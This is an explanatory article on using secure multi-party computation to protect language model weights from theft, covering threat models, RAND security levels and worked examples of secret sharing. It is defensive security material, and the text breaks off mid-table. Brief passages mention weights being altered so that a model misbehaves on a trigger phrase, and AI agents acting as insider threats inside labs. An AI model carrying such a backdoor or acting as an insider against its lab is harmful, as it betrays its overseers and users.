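# Secure multi-party computation for protecting language model weights: what it prevents and what it does not

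## What is being protected, and what is secure multi-party computation?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets parties who do not trust one another compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. For instance, two companies can find out which of them bid more for a contract without either seeing the other's figure. Cryptographers worked out the general theory in the 1980s, but running a large language model this way is much more recent.

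The private input can be a language model itself. The owner splits the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, among several separately run machines, which answer queries together. No machine holds the weights in readable form, so someone who breaks into one finds what looks like noise. How much this protects the owner depends on what the intruder wants and how many of the machines they can reach.

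### The weights and where they lie

A trained model consists of weights, also called parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how the weights combine. The weights are numbers learned by training on a very large body of text, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

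Most of the value of a frontier model is in that file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, chose weights as what to defend because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing the weights has to pay for all of that again. A thief who has copied them needs only the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put in mid-2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word pieces).

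The copy also lacks most of its owner's safeguards. A lab that serves a model over the internet checks accounts, caps usage, logs queries and runs separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, all of which happens outside the weights file. The copy keeps any refusals that the lab trained into the weights, but whoever holds it can weaken them with further training. Nobody can recall the file, either. RAND cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and judged that at least one of them was among the leading models of its day.

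A thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks the two-terabyte file above to half a terabyte. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their components, RAND considered it possible that even a quarter of the weights would give a thief dangerous capabilities.

Ordinary encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, with the keys kept in a separate management system. To answer a query, though, the serving machine has to decrypt the weights, load them into memory and spread them across accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that do the arithmetic. A chip cannot usefully multiply by a number it has only in ordinary encrypted form. Readable weights therefore stay in accelerator memory for as long as the model is in service, which for a commercial model is almost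 always. Other copies exist for training, research and the lab's internal use, and sometimes on a customer's premises, and a thief can target whichever is least protected.

MPC is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The parties compute directly on the split weights, without first putting them back together. Secure hardware and homomorphic encryption have the same aim but use different methods.

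MPC hides numbers, such as a model's weights, but much of what a lab knows is not stored in them. Training recipes and design ideas are found in source code, chat messages and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of them can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. MPC also does not hide the model's architecture, because the parties must know which computation they are carrying out.

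### Four harms

An attacker can do at least four things to a model, of which theft gets most of the attention, and a defence against one may give no protection against the others.

**Copying** gives the attacker permanent possession of the weights, with the consequences just described.

In **unauthorised use**, the attacker runs the model on the owner's machines without taking the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a handful of contract workers at firms labelling data for it had used a security hole to get an API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself to a service. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of those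 it included Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights, so even a perfect defence against copying them would not have prevented this.

**Alteration** means changing the weights or the computation so that the model gives wrong answers, perhaps only when a query contains a trigger phrase. It doesn't involve moving large amounts of data out, so it doesn't set off alarms for bulk transfers.

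**Unavailability** covers deletion, ransom and refusal to take part. A conventional operator guards against it with backups and spare machines. Distributing a model among several organisations can make it more likely, because the service can stop at any of them.

RAND limited its study to the first harm (theft, copying or mimicry of weights) and excluded integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate interfaces. Its security levels therefore cover only that first harm, although journalists sometimes describe them more broadly.

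### Who attacks, and how well the labs hold up

The familiar threat to model weights is theft by outsiders. RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps and armed break-ins, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority.

An engineer with legitimate access does not need to break in, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Software agents now work inside labs' systems too, which makes them insiders of a sort. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes model weight security among its blocking measures in the chapter on misaligned models.

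Cloud operators control the buildings, the machines and much of the software on which somebody else's model runs. For a lab that wants protection from criminals and insiders, RAND recommended that no third-party service have access to the weights and that the machines holding them serve no other customer. The cheapest and fastest way to run MPC puts all the parties in one data centre, which gives a single operator access to every piece of the weights.

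States have the most patience and the widest choice of methods. RAND cited testimony by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. States also bribe staff, extort them or get their own candidates hired, and they can use the law within their own borders. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was recruiting from the CIA as foreign spies targeted AI labs.

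To match defences to attackers, RAND defined five security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Storage on servers only, strong encryption on disk and in transit |
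| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware protection of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights |

Protection of the weights while the model is running begins only at SL4. In mid-2024, RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5 at the time.

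On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, called this "well below what you need" against a state such as China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen recommended network isolation, tighter supply chains and less staff access, all of which could slow the labs' research.

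The rating should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters said it could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic's own account of its security is similar. In August, according to Faisal, it described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing level 2 and solidly reaching level 3. On this evidence, a lab with readable weights on its servers should not count on keeping them from a determined state.

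MPC is not among the measures for any of the five levels, but it could help meet one of their requirements. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Splitting the weights between organisations might supply such a layer, provided the organisations really do have different staff, software and premises.

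### Splitting one weight in two

The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces called shares. Anyone with enough shares can rebuild the value, while anyone with fewer learns nothing about it. For example, a single weight of 0.75 can be split between two parties, A and B.

MPC protocols generally do arithmetic on whole numbers in a fixed range, so the owner first converts the weight. With 8 fractional bits, that means multiplying by 2⁸, or 256:

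0.75 × 256 = 192

The range here is 0 to 65,535, and arithmetic is "modulo 65,536", meaning that it wraps around at 65,536 as hours do on a clock. Negative weights go at the top of the range, so −0.75 becomes 65,536 − 192 = 65,344.

Next the owner draws a random number from the range, with every value equally likely. Say it is 50,123. That number is A's share. B's share is whatever makes the sum come out right:

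192 − 50,123 = −49,931, which wraps around to 15,605

To rebuild the weight, someone adds the two shares to get 65,728, then subtracts 65,536 to return to the range. Dividing the result, 192, by 256 gives 0.75.

A's share contains no information about the weight, because the owner drew it without looking at the weight. B's share alone doesn't reveal anything about the weight either, even though the owner used the weight to calculate it. Suppose an intruder reads 15,605 on B's machine and tries to work backwards. If the weight is 0.75, A must hold 50,123; if it is 0.5 (encoded as 128), 50,059; and if it is −0.75, 49,739. Every possible weight matches exactly one value of A's share, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of those values. B's share is therefore equally likely to be any of the 65,536 values whatever the weight is, so seeing 15,605 does not make any weight more or less likely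 than it was before.

This is stronger protection than a password or an ordinary cipher gives. A faster computer does not help, because the missing information is on the other machine and cannot be computed from one machine's data alone.

The argument holds only if the owner uses a fresh random number for every weight. Suppose the owner reuses 50,123 for a second weight of 0.5. B's second share is then 15,541, and B can subtract it from the first to get 64. Dividing by 256 gives 0.25, the difference between the two weights. In practice, owners often generate the random numbers from a short secret seed instead of drawing each one separately. The protection then also depends on nobody being able to guess the seed or break the generator.

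The protection also starts only when the weights are split. The owner had the readable weights before that, and a thief who finds a forgotten backup of them on a research server gets as much as one who steals all the shares.

### Thresholds and two ways of sharing

A party is one of the separately run machines or organisations that hold shares and take part in the computation. The threshold, t, is the largest number of compromised parties that a scheme tolerates. If t is the threshold for secrecy, an attacker needs t + 1 shares to rebuild the weights.

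The scheme in the example is additive sharing. It extends to any number of parties. All but one get random numbers, and the last gets the weight minus their sum. Rebuilding the weight takes every share, so with n parties the threshold for secrecy is n − 1. This gives the strongest possible protection against theft but leaves the weight as vulnerable as possible to loss, because destroying one share destroys the weight unless someone has kept a backup.

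Shamir sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets the owner choose the threshold. The owner hides the secret as the starting height of a random curve and gives each party one point on it. With a threshold of 1, the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 192 and the slope is 1,000 (a real owner would draw the slope at random), the points for three parties are 1,192, 2,192 and 3,192. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but one point is consistent with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. In this example, the secret survives the loss of one party, but a thief needs to break into only two parties instead of three.

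Whatever the threshold t, security depends on the non-collusion assumption that no attacker controls more than t parties. The mathematics of sharing is exact, but it cannot guarantee that this assumption holds in practice. Three machines that share a system administrator, a cloud account or an unpatched operating system may amount to a single party for an attacker. Three companies in one country may also amount to a single party for that country's government.

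### What a compromised party does, and what the protocol guarantees

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties from malicious ones. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees, like an administrator who secretly copies the contents of a machine's memory. A malicious party may also send false messages, alter its share or stop participating. An intruder who can run their own code on the machine can do all of these things, and running unauthorised code is the first category in RAND's list of attacks. A lab that worries about attacks by states therefore has little reason to settle for protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties.

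Security depends on how many parties are compromised as well as on how they behave. An honest-majority protocol keeps its guarantees only while fewer than half of the parties are compromised, such as one of three or two of five. A dishonest-majority protocol keeps its guarantees even when half or more are compromised, and often when all but one are. Two-party protocols always belong to this harder class, because one compromised party is already half.

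The guarantees themselves come separately, and a protocol can offer one without the others.

- Secrecy: up to t compromised parties learn nothing about the private inputs beyond what their own inputs and outputs already tell them.
- Correctness: any result that the honest parties accept is the right one for the inputs.
- Availability: the honest parties do get a result.

Many protocols against malicious parties provide only "security with abort", which means that the honest parties detect cheating and halt but aren't guaranteed an answer. A stronger guarantee is hardly possible with two parties and additive sharing, because if B stops participating, A has only its share, 50,123, and can't continue.

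The standard guarantees address three of the four harms. Secrecy protects against copying, correctness against alteration, and availability against loss of service. They do not cover the fourth, unauthorised use, because they do not restrict who may submit a query. Unless someone adds a check, the parties will run the protocol for a stolen API key just as they would for a paid one. The definition of secrecy also exempts the output, so even under a flawless protocol an outsider can learn about a model by collecting its answers, which is the basis of model extraction.

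Most research on running language models under MPC aims to protect the user's prompt rather than the model's weights. In a typical setting, a company has a model and a customer has a confidential question, perhaps a medical one. The protocol hides the question from the company and the weights from the customer. In some designs, the company's server holds all the weights in readable form. That is fine for protecting the question, but a thief who breaks into the server can still take the model. Only designs that also split the weights, so that no server holds them in full, help protect against theft from the machines that run the model.

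Even there, a guarantee written for prompts has to be re-examined before it is applied to weights. A prompt passes through the system once, while the same weights are used in every query, so a leak too small to matter for one query can add up over millions. Assuming semi-honest behaviour is often reasonable between a company and its customers, because a company that cheated could lose its business if anyone found out. That deterrent doesn't apply to a foreign intelligence service with access to one of the servers.

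## How does a language model run when no machine holds its weights?

A language model produces its next token almost entirely by multiplying and adding numbers. In the typical model that *PermLLM* (2024) describes, an embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of transformer layers then updates these lists, and a final matrix, the output head, turns the last list into a score for every possible next token. The transformer layers contain most of the weights and do most of the computing.

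To run this chain without reassembling the weights, the machines need a version of every step that takes shares as input and produces shares as output. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) built these versions in *Puma* and used them to run LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Each layer outputs shares that the next layer can use directly, so the machines can run any number of layers without holding a readable weight or activation.

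### Loading the shares

Two servers are enough to show the method. The owner splits every weight as in the earlier example, sends one share to each server, and can then disconnect. The shares take up more space than the original weights because the protocols need a wider range of numbers. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Dong and colleagues use 64-bit numbers, so each share of that model takes up 56 gigabytes.

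The user's software splits the prompt in the same way. Each server then holds one share of every weight and one share of every number that encodes the prompt.

The servers can add two secret numbers without communicating. The earlier weight of 0.75 is encoded as 192 and split into 50,123 and 15,605. A second weight of 0.5 is encoded as 128 and split into 20,000 and 45,664. Server 1 adds its two shares and gets 4,587 after wrapping around at 65,536. Server 2 adds its two and gets 61,269. These results are shares of 320, which stands for 1.25. The servers can also multiply a secret number by a public one without communicating, since each server multiplies its own share by the public number.

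Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, where server 1 holds x₁ and y₁ and server 2 holds x₂ and y₂, then

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Server 1 can compute x₁y₁ and server 2 can compute x₂y₂, but the middle terms, x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, each require one number from each server. If one server sent its shares to the other, the other could reconstruct the secrets.

To embed a token, an ordinary model uses the token's number to pick a row from a table of weights, but a server that knew which row to pick would know the token. The servers instead multiply the whole table by a list that has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Both the list and the table stay secret from the servers. In MPCFormer, the user's software makes this list. In a later system by Dong and colleagues, the servers make it by testing the secret-shared token number against every entry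 in the vocabulary, so that they can load an existing model unchanged.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Before the query arrives, someone draws two random numbers, A and B, computes their product AB, and gives each server a share of each of the three numbers, which together are called a Beaver triple. Beaver triples do not depend on the prompt or the weights, so they can be prepared in bulk.

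Suppose the servers hold shares of an activation X and a weight Y. Each server subtracts its share of A from its share of X, and the two exchange the results, which tells both of them D = X − A. In the same way, both learn E = Y − B. Since X = D + A and Y = E + B,

XY = (D + A)(E + B) = DE + DB + AE + AB

Both servers know D and E, and each holds a share of A, B and AB. Each server can therefore compute its shares of DB and AE without contacting the other, and add them to its share of AB. One server also adds DE, and the two totals are shares of XY.

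For example, let X be 7 and Y be 5, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The triple is A = 31, B = 62 and AB = 1,922, which wraps around to 22.

| Quantity | Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, the activation | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| Y, the weight | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| A | 31 | 90 | 41 |
| B | 62 | 15 | 47 |
| AB | 22 | 58 | 64 |
| D = X − A | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| E = Y − B | 43 | 66 | 77 |

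The servers exchange only their shares of D and E. Then each computes its share of the product:

Server 1: 76 × 43 + 76 × 15 + 90 × 43 + 58 = 8,336, which wraps around to 36

Server 2: 76 × 47 + 41 × 43 + 64 = 5,399, which wraps around to 99

The two shares add up to 135, or 35 after wrapping around, which is 7 × 5.

Neither server has learned the weight, because B hides it in E just as a random share would. The value 43 is equally likely whatever the weight is.

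### Why the traffic need not grow with the weights

The same identity works for matrices, as long as the factors stay in the same order. X is then the list of activations for each token, and Y is a matrix of weights.

Used naively, this would require the servers to send a very large amount of data. In *Sigma*, Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) ran Llama2-7B, which represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. To multiply one token by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the servers would open 4,096 numbers for D and nearly 17 million for E. At 8 bytes per number, each server would send 33 kilobytes for the activations and 134 megabytes for the weights. Over all 7 billion weights, each server would send about 56 gigabytes for every pass through the model.

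*CryptGNN* (2025), which applies MPC to neural networks for graphs, avoids opening the masked weights for every query, and its method carries over to language models. The weights don't change between queries, so masking them with the same B always produces the same E, which gives the servers no new information. The servers therefore open E once, store it and reuse it.

The mask on the activations, A, does have to be fresh each time, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two queries' activations. Each new A needs a new AB, but A is only as large as the activations going into the multiplication, and AB is only as large as those coming out. So once E is in place, the traffic and the size of the new triples depend on the size of the activations, which grows with the length of the text and the width of the model.

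But reusing B makes it a long-term secret. Both servers have E, and the weights are Y = E + B, so anyone who obtains B and breaks into either server can read the weights.

If the weights are public, linear layers need no Beaver triples or communication, because each server can multiply its share of the activations by the weight matrix directly. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) relies on this shortcut, and notes that every linear layer would need both if the weights were secret. Speeds measured with public weights therefore leave out some of the time it would take to run a model with secret weights.

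### Who prepares the triples

A server must not make the triples itself, because it would then have A and B and could remove the masks. Many systems instead use a dealer, a separate helper that generates and distributes the random material but takes no part in answering the query. The dealer never has to receive a prompt or a weight, but it has every mask, so an attacker who controls the dealer and one server can remove the masks even if the other server is intact. The non-collusion assumption therefore has to cover the dealer as well.

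The servers can instead produce the material together in a setup protocol, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. The owner then has one fewer machine to trust, but the preparation takes more work. According to *CryptGNN*, the overhead of the usual cryptographic techniques makes it impractical to generate a new triple for each request.

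### Keeping the numbers in range

The servers must also rescale the result after each multiplication. With 8 fractional bits, 0.75 is encoded as 192 and 0.5 as 128, and the product of these encodings is 24,576. Each encoding is 256 times the value it represents, so their product is 65,536 times the true product. Dividing by 256, a step called truncation, restores the usual scale and gives 96, which represents 0.375. Without truncation, the numbers would soon outgrow the available range and wrap around, making the results wrong.

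A single machine truncates by dropping the last 8 bits, but this doesn't work on shares. Suppose two servers hold 24,576 as the shares 60,000 and 30,112. If each divides its share by 256 and rounds down, they get 234 and 117, which add up to 351 instead of 96. The original shares add up to more than 65,536, and ignoring that wrap-around adds 256 to the answer. The remainders dropped in rounding also add up to 256, so rounding each share separately subtracts 1 from the answer.

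To correct both errors, the servers have to determine whether the shares wrapped around and whether the remainders added up to a whole unit, without revealing either fact. Gupta and colleagues designed an exact truncation protocol that does this with secret comparisons. Several other systems use a faster method in which each server truncates its share alone. The numbers are small enough, relative to the range, that a serious error is unlikely. Gupta and colleagues reject this method, citing a 2023 result that it does not meet the standard definition of security. They list CrypTen, a widely used framework for MPC on neural networks, among the affected systems.

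Real systems use much wider ranges than 65,536. Gupta and colleagues use 12 fractional bits and about 50 bits in total for most of their models, while Dong and colleagues use 18 fractional bits out of 64.

### Through a transformer layer

The token, now a shared list of numbers, enters the first transformer layer. The servers multiply it by three weight matrices to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. They then multiply the query by the keys of all the tokens so far to score each token's relevance. Both factors in this multiplication are activations, so the servers have no mask to reuse from earlier requests.

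The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. The servers use these proportions to take a weighted average of the tokens' values, then multiply the result by another weight matrix to complete the attention step. In the feed-forward step, they multiply each token's numbers by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as GELU to each result, and multiply by a second matrix. Normalisation steps rescale the numbers to keep them in a steady range. The layer also adds its input back to its output, which the servers can do without communicating.

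Softmax, GELU and normalisation account for very little of the arithmetic in an ordinary model, but they are the hardest part to compute under MPC. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites an estimate that non-linear operations like these take over 77% of the running time. They involve exponentials, divisions, square roots and comparisons, but the servers can only add and multiply. Even finding out whether a number is negative takes a special protocol, because the sign depends on the sum of the two shares and neither share reveals it alone.

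The usual approach is to replace each function with an approximation made of sums, products and a few comparisons. GELU is a smooth curve, close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Dong and colleagues therefore use 0 below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between, which meet at −1.95. The largest error of this approximation is about 0.014. The servers must not learn which piece applies, so they compute them all. They multiply each piece by a secret bit, which is 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, and add up the results.

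Softmax takes several steps:

1. The servers find the largest score by comparing scores with each other, and subtract it from all of them, so that none is above 0.
2. They approximate the exponential of each score x by computing (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings in a row. Any score below −14 becomes 0, since its exponential would be too small for 18 fractional bits to represent.
3. They add up the exponentials, compute 1 divided by the total, and multiply each exponential by the result. This replaces a long series of divisions with one.

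To normalise a list of numbers, the servers have to divide each one by the same square root. Dong and colleagues again compute a reciprocal once, here the reciprocal of the square root, and multiply every number by it.

These approximations barely reduce accuracy when they are close enough. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7B with the approximations correctly predicted the missing last word of a passage 69.92% of the time, compared with 70.17% for the ordinary version. But cruder substitutes can ruin a model. When Dong and colleagues replaced the normalisation in BERT-Base, a small language model, with a simpler kind that MPCFormer uses, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, no better than guessing.

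### Function secret sharing

Comparisons on ordinary shares require the servers to exchange many messages. Sigma and the more recent system in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replace most of these messages with material that a dealer prepares in advance. Both use function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number.

The dealer turns a function g into two keys and gives one to each server. Each server applies its key to the same public input x and gets a share of the answer, so that

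g₀(x) + g₁(x) = g(x)

where g₀ and g₁ are the functions that the two keys compute. Neither key reveals g on its own.

This requires an input that both servers can see, but the activations are secret, so the servers reveal only a masked activation, x + r, to each other. Here x is the activation and r is a random number that only the dealer knows in full. The dealer chooses r before the query arrives and creates keys that encode a function that subtracts r and then applies g.

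Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100 and the servers need to test whether a secret x is below 10. The dealer has chosen r = 60. If x is below 10, the masked value x + r is between 60 and 69, so the dealer makes keys that test whether the input is in that interval. With x = 7, the servers open 67, and each applies its key to it without contacting the other. Each gets a random-looking bit, and the two bits combine to 1, meaning yes. A server cannot tell from its key where the interval lies, because it could then work out r. Neither server learns the answer, since each holds only a share of it.

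The same technique can look up an entry in a table without revealing which one, and Gupta and colleagues use it to approximate functions with small tables. They compute GELU by replacing negative inputs with 0 and subtracting a correction. The correction is negligible outside the range from −4 to 4 and is the same for x and −x, so a table of 256 entries is enough. For exponentials, they split a 16-bit input into two halves, look up each half in its own table of 256 entries, and multiply the results, which avoids a single table of 65,536 entries.

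Sigma has a separate hand-designed protocol for each function. Ma and colleagues replaced these with a compiler that generates protocols with the same structure for every such function. The servers open the masked input and use one set of keys to make all the comparisons. They use a second set to look up shares of the coefficients of the polynomial that applies, and then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples.

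As with Beaver triples, each activation needs a fresh mask, and therefore fresh keys. The size of the keys can leak information about the mask, because adding a mask may push an interval past the end of the range and split it in two, which changes the number of intervals. Ma and colleagues pad the keys to a fixed size to prevent this.

Function secret sharing reduces the traffic but requires a great deal of preparation. For 64 tokens on LLaMA-7B, Ma and colleagues needed 134 gigabytes of one-time material. Gupta and colleagues build their function secret sharing keys with the AES cipher, so the keys are safe only as long as nobody can break AES, whereas no amount of computing power can extract a weight from a single additive share.

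### Who sees the answer

After the last layer, the servers multiply the token's list by the output head to get shares of a score for every possible next token. They send these shares to the user, whose software adds them up. In *SecureRouter*, for example, only the client can put the result together. The servers could instead pick the highest-scoring token themselves, using more secret comparisons, and return only that token, so the user would learn less about the model from each answer. To generate another token, the servers take the new one back in as shares and repeat the process.

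### Who still holds readable weights

Whether any of this protects the weights from theft depends on who the parties are.

In Sigma, the client and the model's provider run the computation together, using keys that a dealer prepares. The provider supplies the weights as its private input, so the client cannot read them, but a thief who breaks into the provider's machine still can.

To protect against that thief, the owner has to hand the shares to other machines and stay out of the computation. Zhang and colleagues' *SecureRouter* splits both the weights and the input into shares held by two servers that are assumed not to collude, so neither server can read the model. *SecureRouter* runs on CrypTen, so the doubts about CrypTen's truncation method may apply here too.

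FuseFSS also runs on two servers, but Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, so both servers can read the model and the system protects only the user's data. Its protocols for non-linear functions are compatible with secret-shared weights, so someone could extend the protection to the weights.

Three servers can run the model without a dealer. Dong and colleagues use replicated sharing, in which the owner splits each weight into three random-looking pieces that add up to it and gives each server a different pair. Multiplying two numbers split this way produces nine terms, and some server holds both pieces needed for each term. Each server computes three of the terms and adds them together, along with a random number. The three servers' random numbers sum to zero, so they don't change the product. Each server then sends its result to a neighbour, so that every server again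 holds two of the three pieces.

A server can add up a whole row of products before it sends anything, so the traffic depends on the number of results rather than the number of weights. For LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues measured 1.8 gigabytes of communication to produce one token from an eight-token prompt. That is far less than the 56 gigabytes each server would have to send to open a model of that size under fresh masks.

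The drawback of replicated sharing is that any two of the three servers can rebuild the weights. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, finds no clear winner between Beaver triples, which are more efficient while the query is running, and replicated sharing, which does well once preparation is included. Dong and colleagues also allow the owner to act as one of the three servers, but then one machine in the system holds readable weights. They tested on three servers rented from a single cloud company, which is enough to measure speed but would not keep the weights from that company.

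Larger groups can use packed sharing, a variant of Shamir's scheme that hides several secrets in one curve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed it for image-recognition networks in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* and have not applied it to transformers. To multiply shared values, each server multiplies its own shares of them, which puts the result on a curve of twice the degree. Each server then adds its share of a random mask and sends the sum to one server, which rebuilds the masked result and hands out new shares on a curve of the original degree. The others then subtract their shares of the mask.

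Packing reduces communication but weakens secrecy. If k secrets share a curve of degree d, it takes d + 1 servers to rebuild them all, but only groups of up to d − k + 1 are guaranteed to learn nothing. With seven servers, a curve of degree 3 and two weights per curve, four servers can recover both weights and any two learn nothing. Three servers cannot recover both weights but may learn something about them, whereas without packing they would learn nothing.

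| Arrangement | Who prepares the random material | Who can read the weights during a run | Smallest break-in that exposes all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and model owner | A dealer, or the two parties together | The owner | The owner's machine |
| Two servers, with the owner outside | A dealer, or the servers together | Nobody | Both servers, or one server and the dealer |
| Three servers with replicated shares, with the owner outside | The servers | Nobody | Any two servers |
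| Many servers with packed shares, with the owner outside | The servers | Nobody | d + 1 servers, such as four out of seven |

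## What does a thief gain from one party's share?

A thief who copies one server's disk gets a file of random-looking numbers and a description of the model's architecture. Rebuilding the weights takes t + 1 shares, and fewer reveal nothing about them, so the file's value depends on how hard the other shares are to get.

### Why t shares reveal nothing and t + 1 reveal everything

The earlier argument for two parties extends to any threshold. With Shamir sharing and a threshold of 2, the owner hides a weight s as the starting height of a random curve

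f(x) = s + ax + bx²

and gives f(1) to party 1, f(2) to party 2 and so on. To keep the numbers small, let the arithmetic wrap around at the prime 101. If s is 42 and the owner draws a = 17 and b = 5, the first three shares are 64, 96 and 37.

A thief who steals the first two shares can test every possible weight against them. A weight of 42 fits if a = 17 and b = 5, a weight of 43 fits if a = 66 and b = 56, and a weight of 0 fits if a = 80 and b = 85. For each weight, exactly one pair of a and b fits, because the two shares give two equations for two unknowns. The owner was equally likely to draw any of the 10,201 pairs, so the stolen shares give the thief no evidence for one weight over another.

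In general, t stolen shares give t equations for the t random numbers in the curve, and for each possible weight, exactly one choice of those numbers satisfies the equations. A thief with unlimited computing power could list every possible weight, but each would be just as likely as before the theft.

With a third share, the thief has three equations for three unknowns, and only one weight fits. The thief can calculate it directly, because for parties 1, 2 and 3 the weight is always 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Here that is 192 − 288 + 37 = −59, which wraps around to 42. An ordinary computer could do this for 7 billion weights in minutes. Shamir proved in *How to Share a Secret* that, for any threshold, that many shares determine the secret and fewer reveal nothing about it.

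The owner draws fresh random numbers for every weight, so the guarantee for one weight extends to the whole file. If the owner generates those numbers from a short seed, the guarantee no longer holds against a thief with unlimited computing power. With two parties, a thief who has B's share could generate a candidate for A's share from each possible seed, add it to B's, and check whether the result resembles a model rather than noise. No existing computer could try every 128-bit seed.

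### A stolen file and a watched server

An intruder who stays on a server while it answers queries sees, besides the share file, the server's shares of the activations and Beaver triples and every message from the other servers. The argument about curves does not cover those messages, so the protocol needs a separate secrecy proof.

Cryptographers usually prove this by simulation. They describe how to fake a record of everything the server sees, using only what the server is allowed to know, and prove that nobody can tell the fake from a real record. Since the fake was made without the weights, the real record cannot help anyone find them.

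In a multiplication with a Beaver triple, the masked values D and E look uniformly random to the server, so anyone could fake them by drawing random numbers. If the dealer is honest and the randomness is true, even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't distinguish the fake values from the real ones.

Other parts of a practical system usually give weaker protection than random shares do. Two servers that make their own triples have to rely on cryptography that a powerful enough computer could break, and Sigma's keys are only as strong as AES. The doubt about CrypTen's truncation method also concerns live runs and does not make a stolen share file more useful. An intruder who records a server's runs today could return to the recording after a breakthrough in code-breaking, but no such breakthrough would make a properly random share readable on its own.

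The links between the machines also need protection. *Privacy-Preserving Power Flow Analysis via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2024), a paper on electricity grids, assumes that the parties communicate only over encrypted and authenticated channels. A language model's shares need the same protection from the moment the owner sends them out. An eavesdropper who recorded all the shares in transit and later broke the encryption could reconstruct the whole model without access to any server.

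### Shares stolen years apart

Shares stolen at different times all count toward the threshold. If the shares never change, a thief who copies one this year and another next year can combine them, even if the first victim found the break-in and repaired the server. *PROPYLA* (2017), a long-term storage system, guards against this by having the shareholders periodically replace their shares with new ones unrelated to the old. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing.

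The parties can change their shares without rebuilding the secret. In *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a scheme for splitting a digital-signature key, each party makes random shares of zero, sends one to every other party, and adds the shares it receives to its current share. Every party's share changes, but the secret doesn't, because only zero was added to it.

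In the earlier example, a weight is encoded as 192, with a threshold of 1 and shares of 1,192, 2,192 and 3,192. The three parties draw slopes of 400, 250 and 50 for lines that start at zero. Party 1 receives the height of each line at 1, party 2 the height at 2, and party 3 the height at 3.

| Party | Old share | Shares of zero received | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,192 | 400 + 250 + 50 = 700 | 1,892 |
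| 2 | 2,192 | 800 + 500 + 100 = 1,400 | 3,592 |
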